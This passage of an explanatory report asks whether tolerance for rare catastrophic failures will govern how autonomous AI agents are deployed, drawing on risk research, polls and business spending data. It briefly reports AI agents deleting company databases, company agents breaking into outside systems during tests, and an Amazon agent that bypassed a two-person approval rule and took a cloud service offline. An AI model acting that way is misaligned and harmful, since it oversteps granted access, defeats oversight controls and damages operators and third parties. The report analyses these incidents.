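# Will tolerance for rare catastrophic failures decide how autonomous agents are deployed?

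## The question and the argument behind it

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that carries out a multi-step task by acting on software or the physical world, with limited supervision. It might edit files, run commands, send messages, pay invoices or steer a car, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. Today's software agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to tools that let it act.

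AI agents occasionally do severe damage. Some have deleted company databases, and in 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered real outside systems during tests. Far more often, agents do the work cheaply and fast, and people give them more of it. Risk researchers have long studied how much danger people will accept for a given benefit, which they call risk tolerance, and most of what they know comes from older technologies such as nuclear power and cars. The question is whether tolerance for rare, severe failures will determine how much agents may do on their own, and whether people will respond to those failures by designing safer agents or by getting used to the danger.

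### What people decide when they deploy an agent

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in what they require a system to do at minimum. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition makes agents easy to count, but it includes a system that looks up one fact while its user watches. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, require somewhat more of the system, which must reason with some degree of autonomy and act toward goals that a user has set. Autonomy here means how much an agent may do before a person must approve or check it. According to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a highly autonomous agent decides and executes on its own, while an agent with little autonomy pauses for approval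 at frequent checkpoints.

Whoever deploys an agent chooses its tasks, its permissions, how closely someone checks it and how easily someone can undo what it does. One firm might let a coding agent propose changes to a copy of its software, which an engineer reviews before anything goes live. Another might give the same agent the password to the live customer database and read a summary in the evening. Wang and colleagues studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that these choices, along with the underlying model, determine what a person can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails. The incidents come from public databases, so the counts reflect what people reported, not how often agents fail. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that financial losses also depend on where an agent is used, since one model can be harmless in a test environment,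 costly when it moves a company's live software, and catastrophic in a regulated financial operation.

Practitioners have fairly definite views, at least about permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 56.1% would never grant it root access, which means full control of the machine. These answers are self-reported, and people may allow agents more access in practice when they are busy.

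*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether an action can be undone, which depends on the action itself, from whether a person must approve it, which depends on how people have arranged the supervision. A payment is as hard to get back when a careful accountant approved it as when the agent sent it alone. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible in its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, and work in an isolated test environment as reversible. Preparation can make some irreversible actions reversible. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed keeps backups so that a bad deletion does little harm.

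Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic had a model classify almost a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a customer's agent. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls.

### Whose catastrophe

A catastrophic failure is one whose damage is very large for whoever suffers it and hard or impossible to reverse. The definition is relative because a $100,000 loss that a bank could easily absorb may put a bakery out of business. Insurers reserve "catastrophe" for events that cost roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies "catastrophic" to any behavior that must never occur in the real world. Neither usage would cover a founder who loses their only database, but that founder's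 next decision about agents is the kind of reaction this report examines.

The loss may fall on the user, as it did with the founder, or on third parties or society. Wang and colleagues describe a case of harm to third parties, in which Amazon had assigned an agent called Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. On harm to society, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for losses above $50 billion. They have in mind events such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and for comparison they put US losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001 at roughly $150 billion in today's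 money. Predictions of how people would react to an agent failure on that scale have to rely on analogies like this one.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) expects a steady stream of "normal AI accidents". The phrase adapts Charles Perrow's argument that complex and tightly connected systems will produce some accidents whatever safety devices people add. Each AI accident would cost from millions to billions of dollars. None would amount to a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out much of the benefit of AI.

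After a failure, users can take back a permission or stop using the agent. Business buyers can slow a project down, and Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing AI projects because they feared errors and malfunctions. Developers can redesign the agent or change its default settings. Investors can withhold money, insurers can charge more or refuse cover, and regulators can impose conditions or a ban. Trout and colleagues think that after a large enough disaster, insurers, investors and business customers could all pull back at the same time as regulators tighten the rules.

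### An agent that saves two dollars a task

These groups do not see the same evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how far apart their views can be. Suppose an agent saves its user $2 on every task, and once in 100,000 tasks it destroys something worth $100,000 to that user. The expected loss per task is the probability times the damage:

(1 / 100,000) × $100,000 = $1

On average, then, the agent provides a net benefit of one dollar per task. Suppose that 10,000 users each run 10,000 tasks a year.

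| In one year | One user | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Savings | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Expected failures | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Expected losses | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Chance of no failure at all | about 90% | practically zero |

The 90% is the chance that a single task goes well, raised to the power of 10,000: (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905. So about nine users in ten finish the year $20,000 better off and without a disaster, while the public could read accurate reports of nearly three disasters a day.

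A user with a clean record has learned very little about the agent's safety, though. If the agent were two and a half times as dangerous, failing once in 40,000 tasks, the expected loss would rise to $2.50 a task, more than the agent saves. A user would still have about a 78% chance of a year without a failure. Users who rely on their own experience will therefore probably give a bad agent more autonomy almost as readily as a good one. If restraint comes, it is more likely to start with people who see failures across all users, such as developers, insurers, regulators and anyone who follows the news.

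Testing before release does not close the gap. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. They give the general formula for the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries, where *p*ᵢ is the chance that query *i* produces one:

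1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A developer who tested the $2 agent on 1,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. Jones and colleagues try to address this problem by measuring how close each test query comes to producing a failure and extrapolating from the worst ones. Their method works fairly well but is not perfectly accurate.

Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from rare, very large losses. In the example, it accounts for the whole dollar. An average hides it. The mean loss is $10,000 a year, but a user loses either nothing or $100,000, or more in a very bad year. One way to measure the tail, which Xu and colleagues build into their insurance prices, is to average only the worst 5% of cases. For these users' yearly losses, that average is about $110,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves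 safety out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would score well.

For many agents, most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against what the agent had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer wasted effort and lost trust but suffered no irreversible damage. The study's method misses any damage that the developer did not notice or mention, but the results suggest that ordinary users often experience mild failures and hardly ever experience severe ones.

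The number of failures also depends on exposure, meaning how much work, access and running time people give agents. If developers made the $2 agent ten times safer and users then gave it ten times the work, there would still be 1,000 failures a year. Something like this may already have happened with AI in general. Trout and colleagues compared an index of reported incidents with an index of use from 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while use multiplied by about four and a half. Over the period, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, but total incidents still quadrupled. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of harm, so the direction of these trends is more reliable than the exact figures.

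The example simplifies in ways that matter later. It gives every user the same risk, which Xu and colleagues contradict. It also treats failures as independent, but Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect in a shared model could cause a year's worth of failures in a week.

Even so, it gives a baseline for judging tolerance. Under the rule that Xu and colleagues propose, a check on an agent is worth making when the expected loss it prevents is at least as large as its cost. For the $2 agent, a human review that caught every failure would be worth at most $1 a task, which buys perhaps a minute of an engineer's time. A well-informed user who pays $3 for that review is less tolerant of the rare loss than the average alone would justify. If a user refuses to pay even ten cents, they may be more tolerant of the loss or may not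 have understood the odds, and it is hard for an observer to tell which.

### The argument in four premises

Anyone who expects tolerance to decide how people deploy agents, and to make agents safer along the way, relies on four premises:

1. People have a tolerance for rare, severe failures, and it guides their choices.
2. They learn of the failures and judge their frequency roughly right.
3. Their reactions make agents safer, and neither heavier use nor lower standards cancel the gain.
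4. Those who choose the risk bear its losses.

If all of this holds, people give agents more autonomy until a further increase would add more risk than they will accept for the benefit. After a run of failures, they reduce that autonomy, and developers who want their business have to fix what went wrong.

Commercial aviation shows that an explicit tolerance for failure can guide decisions. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No comparable number governs agents in general. Rabanser and colleagues think the standard should rise with autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works autonomously.

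The $2 example already gives reason to doubt that people judge the frequency of failure correctly, since most users never experience one. It also shows how growing exposure can cancel out an improvement in safety. The premise about who bears the losses may be the weakest. If the $100,000 loss falls on the user's customers instead, the user gains $2 a task, risks nothing, and has no financial reason to refuse an agent that fails ten times as often and does $10 of expected harm for every $2 it saves. Economists call this an externality, a loss that falls on someone other than the person who chose to take the risk. Developers may escape the loss as well, since Xu and colleagues observe that providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damage. Deployment would then still depend on tolerance for failure, but mainly the tolerance of people with little to lose.

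The main rival explanations are that capability, cost savings, competition and the law determine how far people deploy agents, regardless of how anyone feels about rare disasters. Anthropic's figures from early 2026 are some evidence that capability is not the only factor. The longest stretches for which users let its coding agent work without stopping grew smoothly across model releases, but they should have jumped with new releases if capability alone were responsible. Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Fear of a catastrophe might explain why people held back, but so might habit or a shortage of tasks long enough to hand over.

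## Acceptable risk: what people choose and what they say

Testing whether tolerance for failure guides people's choices requires a way to measure that tolerance. Some risk researchers infer it from what people choose (revealed preference), while others ask people directly (expressed preference). For AI in late 2026, the two methods give nearly opposite results. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast and needs stricter control, but businesses keep buying more of it.

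### Starr's method

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked for years on nuclear power, proposed a way to measure revealed preferences to find out how safe a new technology would have to be before the public accepted it. He assumed that, through long trial and error, society had already reached a roughly optimal balance between the dangers and benefits of older activities such as driving, flying and mining. Accident statistics would then show where that balance lay.

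Starr began by dividing the deaths an activity caused by the time people spent exposed to it:

risk = deaths per year / hours of exposure per year

Roughly 50,000 Americans a year died on the roads in the late 1960s. If Americans spent about 50 billion hours a year in vehicles, the risk was one death per million hours, which is close to Starr's figure. Disease killed at a similar rate, averaged over the whole population and every hour of the year, and Starr suspected that people unconsciously judge other dangers against that rate.

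He then put a dollar value on the benefit. For a voluntary activity such as skiing or private flying, he used what the average participant spent on it in a year. For an involuntary one, such as living with the electricity supply, he estimated how much the activity added to a person's annual income. When he plotted risk against benefit, people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones that brought a similar benefit. From wages and accident rates in mining, he also inferred that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit:

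accepted risk ∝ benefit³

Under Starr's cube law, people accept eight times the risk when the benefit doubles. The law gives strange results if applied literally to the $2 agent. Suppose the agent's expected loss of $1 a task is the most the user will accept. If a better version saved $4 a task, the law would predict that the same user accepts an expected loss of $8, and so goes from gaining $1 a task on average to losing $4. Starr measured risk in deaths, and his mining data covered a narrow range of wages, so he had no reason to expect the law to hold this far outside his data.

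In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data, using regression to fit the curves, and got quite different relationships. They concluded that the results depended too much on the assumptions and on how the data were handled to support either the cube law or a fixed factor of 1,000. The looser idea that people accept more danger when they choose it has held up much better than the numbers.

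Starr's method fails at the first step when applied to agents, because there seems to be no public count of severe failures per hour of agent work. His assumption of a long period of adjustment fits even less well. Cars had been in mass use for about half a century when he wrote. By contrast, businesses' average monthly spending on tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for their models, grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). Ramp sells corporate cards and spending software, so it can see what its customers buy. Buyers whose habits change that quickly have probably not reached any kind of balance.

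### Asking people instead

People may also live with a danger without thinking it reasonable. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, about 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations, alcohol, motor vehicles and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their spouses. Some rated each item's benefits to society. Others rated its risk of death, giving the least risky item a 10 and scaling the rest in proportion, so a rating of 100 meant ten times the risk.

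Everyone then judged whether each item was safe enough, and if it was not, how many times safer it would have to become. "Safe enough" did not mean free of risk. The researchers defined it as the point beyond which more safety would no longer be worth what it cost in money or restrictions. They could then calculate an acceptable level for each item:

acceptable risk = perceived risk / required improvement in safety

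An activity that someone rated at 200 and wanted to be four times safer would have an acceptable risk of 50.

The participants wanted most of the 30 items to be safer, although Starr's assumption implied that they should be fairly content with risks society had lived with for decades. They also saw almost no relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefit. Something like Starr's pattern, including a double standard, appeared only in the levels of risk they considered acceptable, not in the existing levels. They would accept somewhat more risk from activities with large benefits and, for a given benefit, from those that were voluntary, familiar, well understood and under the control of the person exposed. Dread, which they also rated, mattered too.

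The sample was small and came from one town, and its members were probably more interested in public affairs than most people. A bigger problem with expressed preferences is that people don't have to act on them. A participant could ask for cars to be five times safer without paying for a safer car or driving any less, whereas Starr's skiers had at least paid to ski.

### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

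Some of the conflict between the two methods comes from the word "accept". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of workplace safety, drew a helpful distinction in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988). People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the HSE divided risks into three bands:

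| Band | A person's risk of death per year | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | From those limits down to about 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the gain |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in 1,000,000 | Maintain the existing precautions |

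The HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, than for workers, who get a wage in return. Starr described the same kind of double standard, but his factor was 1,000. Under a separate guideline for disasters, the HSE proposed to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

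The HSE requires more in the middle band than the break-even rule that Xu and colleagues propose for checks on agents. If reviewing the $2 agent cost $1.50 and prevented $1 of expected loss, their rule would not justify the review. The HSE would generally still require it, because $1.50 is not grossly out of proportion to $1. The HSE sets no single ratio for "grossly", so each case is open to argument.

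Most agent failures destroy data or money, so the HSE's limits, which are expressed in deaths, can't be applied to them directly. Its distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it still applies. A person who uses an agent every day may be doing either, and usage figures look the same in both cases. Someone who tolerates the risks, rather than accepting them, wants the agent made safer and trusts someone to do it.

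### What Americans said in 2026

By this standard, few Americans accept the risks of AI as they are. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults (margin of error 2.9 points). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

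More people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, respondents chose from four options. 47% said AI companies should slow down, while 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference earlier that month.

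Quinnipiac also came closer than most pollsters to asking about a trade-off. It found 86% in favor of making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. The question didn't specify how much development would slow, and support might shrink if respondents had to give up a particular medical advance or pay more for a product. However, support would have to fall by 36 points to lose its majority.

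These questions are mostly about AI in general, and agents are only part of what worries people. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so.

The most direct evidence on autonomy comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. It asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision in any of these without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% would not let AI play any part. More people would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% willing to let it help with hiring decisions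 if a person had the last word. The researchers drew the sample from an opt-in online panel and reweighted it to match the population, so it is somewhat less reliable than a random sample like AP-NORC's.

Worry does not seem to keep people away from AI. The share of adults who had tried at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the Rutgers survey, and 27% now use AI every day. The share who say AI makes them angry also rose, from 19% to 30%. Regular use does not seem to reassure people, since 48% of daily users say they are worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% for all adults.

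General opinion of AI changed little after the 2026 break-ins by AI companies' agents. In a Quinnipiac poll that March, before the break-ins, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described this as a sharp increase on the previous April. In September, after the break-ins, the figure was 53%.

Other polls show opinion shifting more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which uses a similar question about harm, found that the share answering "more harm than good" rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though it had been 40% in 2023. Concern about jobs may explain some of the recent rise, since the share expecting AI to reduce employment also rose, from 73% to 79%. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from mid-September,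 suggests that some specific worries grew after the break-ins even if the overall verdict barely moved.

None of this is as precise as the Oregon study, which asked people to estimate how much safer each technology should be. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) at least has separate ratings of risk and benefit. It found that 40.3% of Americans consider generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% consider it that risky for themselves. The figures for benefits were nearly equal, at 21.7% for society and 21.1% for themselves. A fair number of people, then, seem to see using AI as a reasonable personal choice that adds to a problem for everyone else.

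People can also tell a pollster that a risk is grave without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer, in which 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who expect extinction but rank it below the cost of living may not quite believe their answer, or they may think their vote can't do anything about it.

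The HSE's definition of tolerating a risk includes confidence that someone is controlling it, and most Americans lack that confidence. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 27% told Gallup that they trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. About four in ten told AP-NORC that they trust neither political party on AI. A public this distrustful will probably support new restrictions after a failure it notices, but politicians can put them off because AI is a low priority for the public.

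### What businesses bought

Buyers could have reacted much faster than voters. Ramp's monthly figures cover the months before and after the first break-ins became public in July, and show no retreat by October. The table's July figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, except the one for the heaviest spenders, which Ramp later revised. The October figures come from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

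| US businesses on Ramp | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share paying Anthropic | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| Share paying OpenAI | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee, top 1% of firms | $7,976 | $10,200 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee, top 10% of firms | $650 | $801 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee, median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 |

In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for an AI product, up one percentage point from September. Ramp revises its estimates as late transactions arrive, and its figure for the top 1% fluctuates because the group is small, so the increases in spending may be smaller than they look.

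August was the one month when the change in spending could look like a reaction. Spending per employee fell by 9.7% among the top 1% of firms, which account for about 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Total growth also slowed, from 42% in July to 1.5% over August and September, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report.

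Price cuts explain much, and perhaps all, of this. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* attributes the August fall to lower prices, engineers' summer holidays and a shift toward cheaper models, and does not mention the break-ins. The average price businesses paid for a million tokens had dropped from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, OpenAI's average price had fallen by 38% and Anthropic's by 22% since the start of August. If the top firms paid similar prices, they bought more tokens than before even though they spent a tenth less.

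The same arithmetic applies to October, when total spending rose by 1.65% and the average price fell by about 21%:

1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.29

If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses bought about 29% more tokens in a single month. Tokens are a better guide to exposure than spending is, because exposure depends on how much work agents do. They are still an imperfect guide, since some go to chatbots and a token from a cheap model may do less than one from an expensive model. Falling prices also undermine Starr's use of spending as a measure of benefit. By that measure, AI became less valuable to the top firms in August, even though they were probably using more of it.

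Firms had already begun to economize before July. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported in early June that Uber had capped its employees' use of AI after spending a year's budget for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in four months. The slowdown after July continued that trend, and spending data alone can't show whether fear of incidents added to it. A 21% price cut could easily have obscured a small effect. If the effect had been large, with many firms giving up agents altogether, the share of firms that pay for AI would have fallen, but it rose.

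The evidence so far concerns how much AI businesses use, and they could use a lot while supervising it closely. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for signs of autonomy in the timing of use. If agents worked around the clock without direction, each day would account for about 14.3% of the week's tokens. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of ordinary card transactions (6.5%). Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

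That seems right about who starts the work. The weekly pattern is weaker evidence about supervision, because an engineer can start an agent on Tuesday morning and not check it until after lunch. An unsupervised agent that answers customers would also be quiet on Sundays if the customers were. The drop in Sunday's share might come from AI spreading from enthusiasts, who work weekends, to people with ordinary office jobs. Still, a company that had handed whole projects to agents would have little reason to pause them at weekends, and few companies on Ramp appear to have handed over projects in this way.

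Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026), an investor, compares Ramp's adoption rate of 55.9% for September with a Census Bureau survey from the period to early May, in which 19.8% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Benaich also points out that paying for a product does not show that anyone uses it. Month-to-month changes in Ramp's figures are therefore more informative than their level.

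### How far use reveals tolerance

Businesses and workers keep using agents, whatever they tell pollsters about the risk. To infer from this that they tolerate the risk, we must assume that the people using agents know the risk, choose it for themselves, bear its consequences and could reasonably refuse it. All of these assumptions are doubtful, some more than others.

Users do not know how often agents fail. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when researchers asked them to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, daily users got 49% right on average, about the same as guessing and hardly better than the 48% for adults in general. The quiz did not ask about failure rates, but people who do badly on the basics are unlikely to know how often an agent deletes the wrong database. Even a well-informed user would struggle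 to find out, since developers rarely publish such figures. If someone uses an agent that fails once in 40,000 tasks, believing that it fails once in a million, their choice shows only that they would accept one failure in a million.

Employers often make the choice, too. In the same survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone in the second group does use it, about 70% of those who use AI at work are required to. Managers also influence how much employees use it. Axios reports that Amazon ran an internal leaderboard of token use until employees climbed it by running throwaway tasks, and that an executive had to ask staff not to use AI for its own sake. More recently, companies have set defaults that steer employees toward cheaper models. Spending figures therefore reflect what employers want far more than what employees will tolerate. They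 are still evidence of what employers will tolerate, because employers bear some of the losses when an agent destroys company data.

Third parties never chose to take the risk. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks that customer chatbots may be the reason. Customers who talk to these chatbots appear in the data only through the company's decision to buy. Many may not know that they are dealing with AI, and in the Rutgers survey 76% wanted companies to tell customers when AI makes decisions about them. Starr would have classed their risk as involuntary and expected them to tolerate far less of it. With his method, however, he could infer their tolerance only from the level of risk the company has already settled on.

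People may also accept a risk because refusing it would leave them worse off. This objection already applied to Starr's mining data, since a miner who went underground for slightly higher pay may have had no other job within reach. An employee whose job requires AI is in a similar position, though a safer one. A company with serious doubts about agents might still adopt them for fear that competitors who use them will undercut it.

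For businesses, however, this objection is weaker than it sounds, because they often refuse AI products that cost too much. Ramp found that Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable and most expensive model on sale in July, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month. By September, the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped from 53% of token use to 45%, as firms moved routine work to models that were nearly as good. Firms could have been equally selective about autonomy by keeping an agent but removing its access to live systems. Some may have done so, since withdrawing access is free and doesn't show up in spending records.

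The businesses in these data probably won't give up agents because of failures at other companies, at least while prices keep falling. They already keep most AI work within office hours, but cost and convenience seem to explain that at least as well as fear does. If businesses are forced to cut autonomy more broadly, the cause is more likely to be a loss of their own, or a government adopting the safety standards that 86% of Americans say they want.

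## Dread: why some failures alarm more than their toll

Governments are more likely to restrict agents after a failure that frightens people, but the direct damage a failure does is a poor predictor of how much it will frighten them. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably killed nobody, yet *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) counts it among the costliest accidents for society in American history. The paper also notes that the public took little interest in indoor radon or in driving without a seat belt, although experts had documented both dangers well.

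### Slovic's two factors

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the Oregon study of acceptable risk, spent much of the next decade studying what makes a hazard seem risky. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many scales, such as from "controllable" to "uncontrollable", and looked for patterns in the answers. Psychologists call this approach the psychometric paradigm, and Slovic summarized its results in *Perception of Risk* (1987).

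The ratings overlapped a lot. Hazards that seemed uncontrollable, for instance, usually seemed involuntary and catastrophic as well. Slovic therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores. With two factors, a hazard's average rating on any scale is roughly

rating ≈ *a* × dread + *b* × unfamiliarity

Each hazard has its own scores for dread and unfamiliarity, and each scale has its own weights, *a* and *b*. The "uncontrollable" scale has a large *a* and a small *b*, and the "new" scale has the reverse.

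| Factor | A hazard scores high when people rate it as |
|---|---|
| Dread | Uncontrollable, dreaded, fatal, likely to kill many people at once, a threat to the whole world, unfair in who bears it, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce, increasing, involuntary |
| Unfamiliarity | Hard to observe, unknown to the people exposed, delayed in its effects, new, unknown to science |

Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles scored low on both. Handguns were fairly high on dread but familiar, while microwave ovens were unfamiliar but caused little dread. Dread predicted laypeople's opinions better than unfamiliarity did. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected deaths more closely.

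The correlation doesn't show that dread causes the demand for regulation, because someone who already dislikes nuclear power may rate it badly on every scale. The scores are also averages, which hide disagreement between people, so they are more useful for comparing hazards than for predicting what any one person will do.

### Signal value and Three Mile Island

An accident also has signal value, which is the information it seems to give people about future accidents. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of a train wreck, which may kill many people but cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more alarm if people conclude that the experts don't understand or can't control the technology.

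Signal value is one part of the researchers' model of the social amplification of risk, which describes how a society strengthens or weakens its response to a danger. In the first stage, scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on information about an event, selecting and altering it as they do. In the second, people interpret what they have heard and act on it, and their actions have further consequences.

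The Three Mile Island accident released only a small amount of radioactivity, but news organizations covered it on an enormous scale, which kept public attention on nuclear power and away from other risks. During the accident, they reported that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days and blow the top off the reactor. In the model, information can amplify a risk through its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolizes. The coverage of Three Mile Island was heavy and dramatic, and people already associated nuclear power with mushroom clouds.

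The reaction cost far more than the release of radioactivity. The accident devastated the utility that owned the plant. Regulators tightened their rules, operators around the world ran their reactors less, and public opposition grew. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that concern had spread to chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Some of the response may have increased the physical danger, because operators shut down and restarted plants more often for safety checks, and shutdowns and restarts are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

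A company's failure can also hurt its innocent competitors. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than 25%. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about one another's failures, since many people would struggle to say which company's agent had failed.

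The model works better for explaining a reaction afterwards than for predicting one, because a response can grow or shrink at so many steps that the model fits almost any outcome. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as a framework that still needed testing. Testing it properly requires checking whether people changed their behavior and what happened to them when they did.

### The cost of avoiding planes

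After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of them drove instead and died on the road. His *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) defines a dread risk more narrowly than Slovic's factor, as an unlikely event that kills many people at once. The attacks fit this definition, but the preventable errors that kill tens of thousands of patients in American hospitals each year do not, because those patients die separately.

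Passenger miles flown in October, November and December 2001 were 20%, 17% and 12% lower than a year earlier. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer compared the growth of road traffic before and after the September 11 attacks. He expected the biggest change on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic.

| Change from a year earlier | All roads | Rural interstates |
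|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

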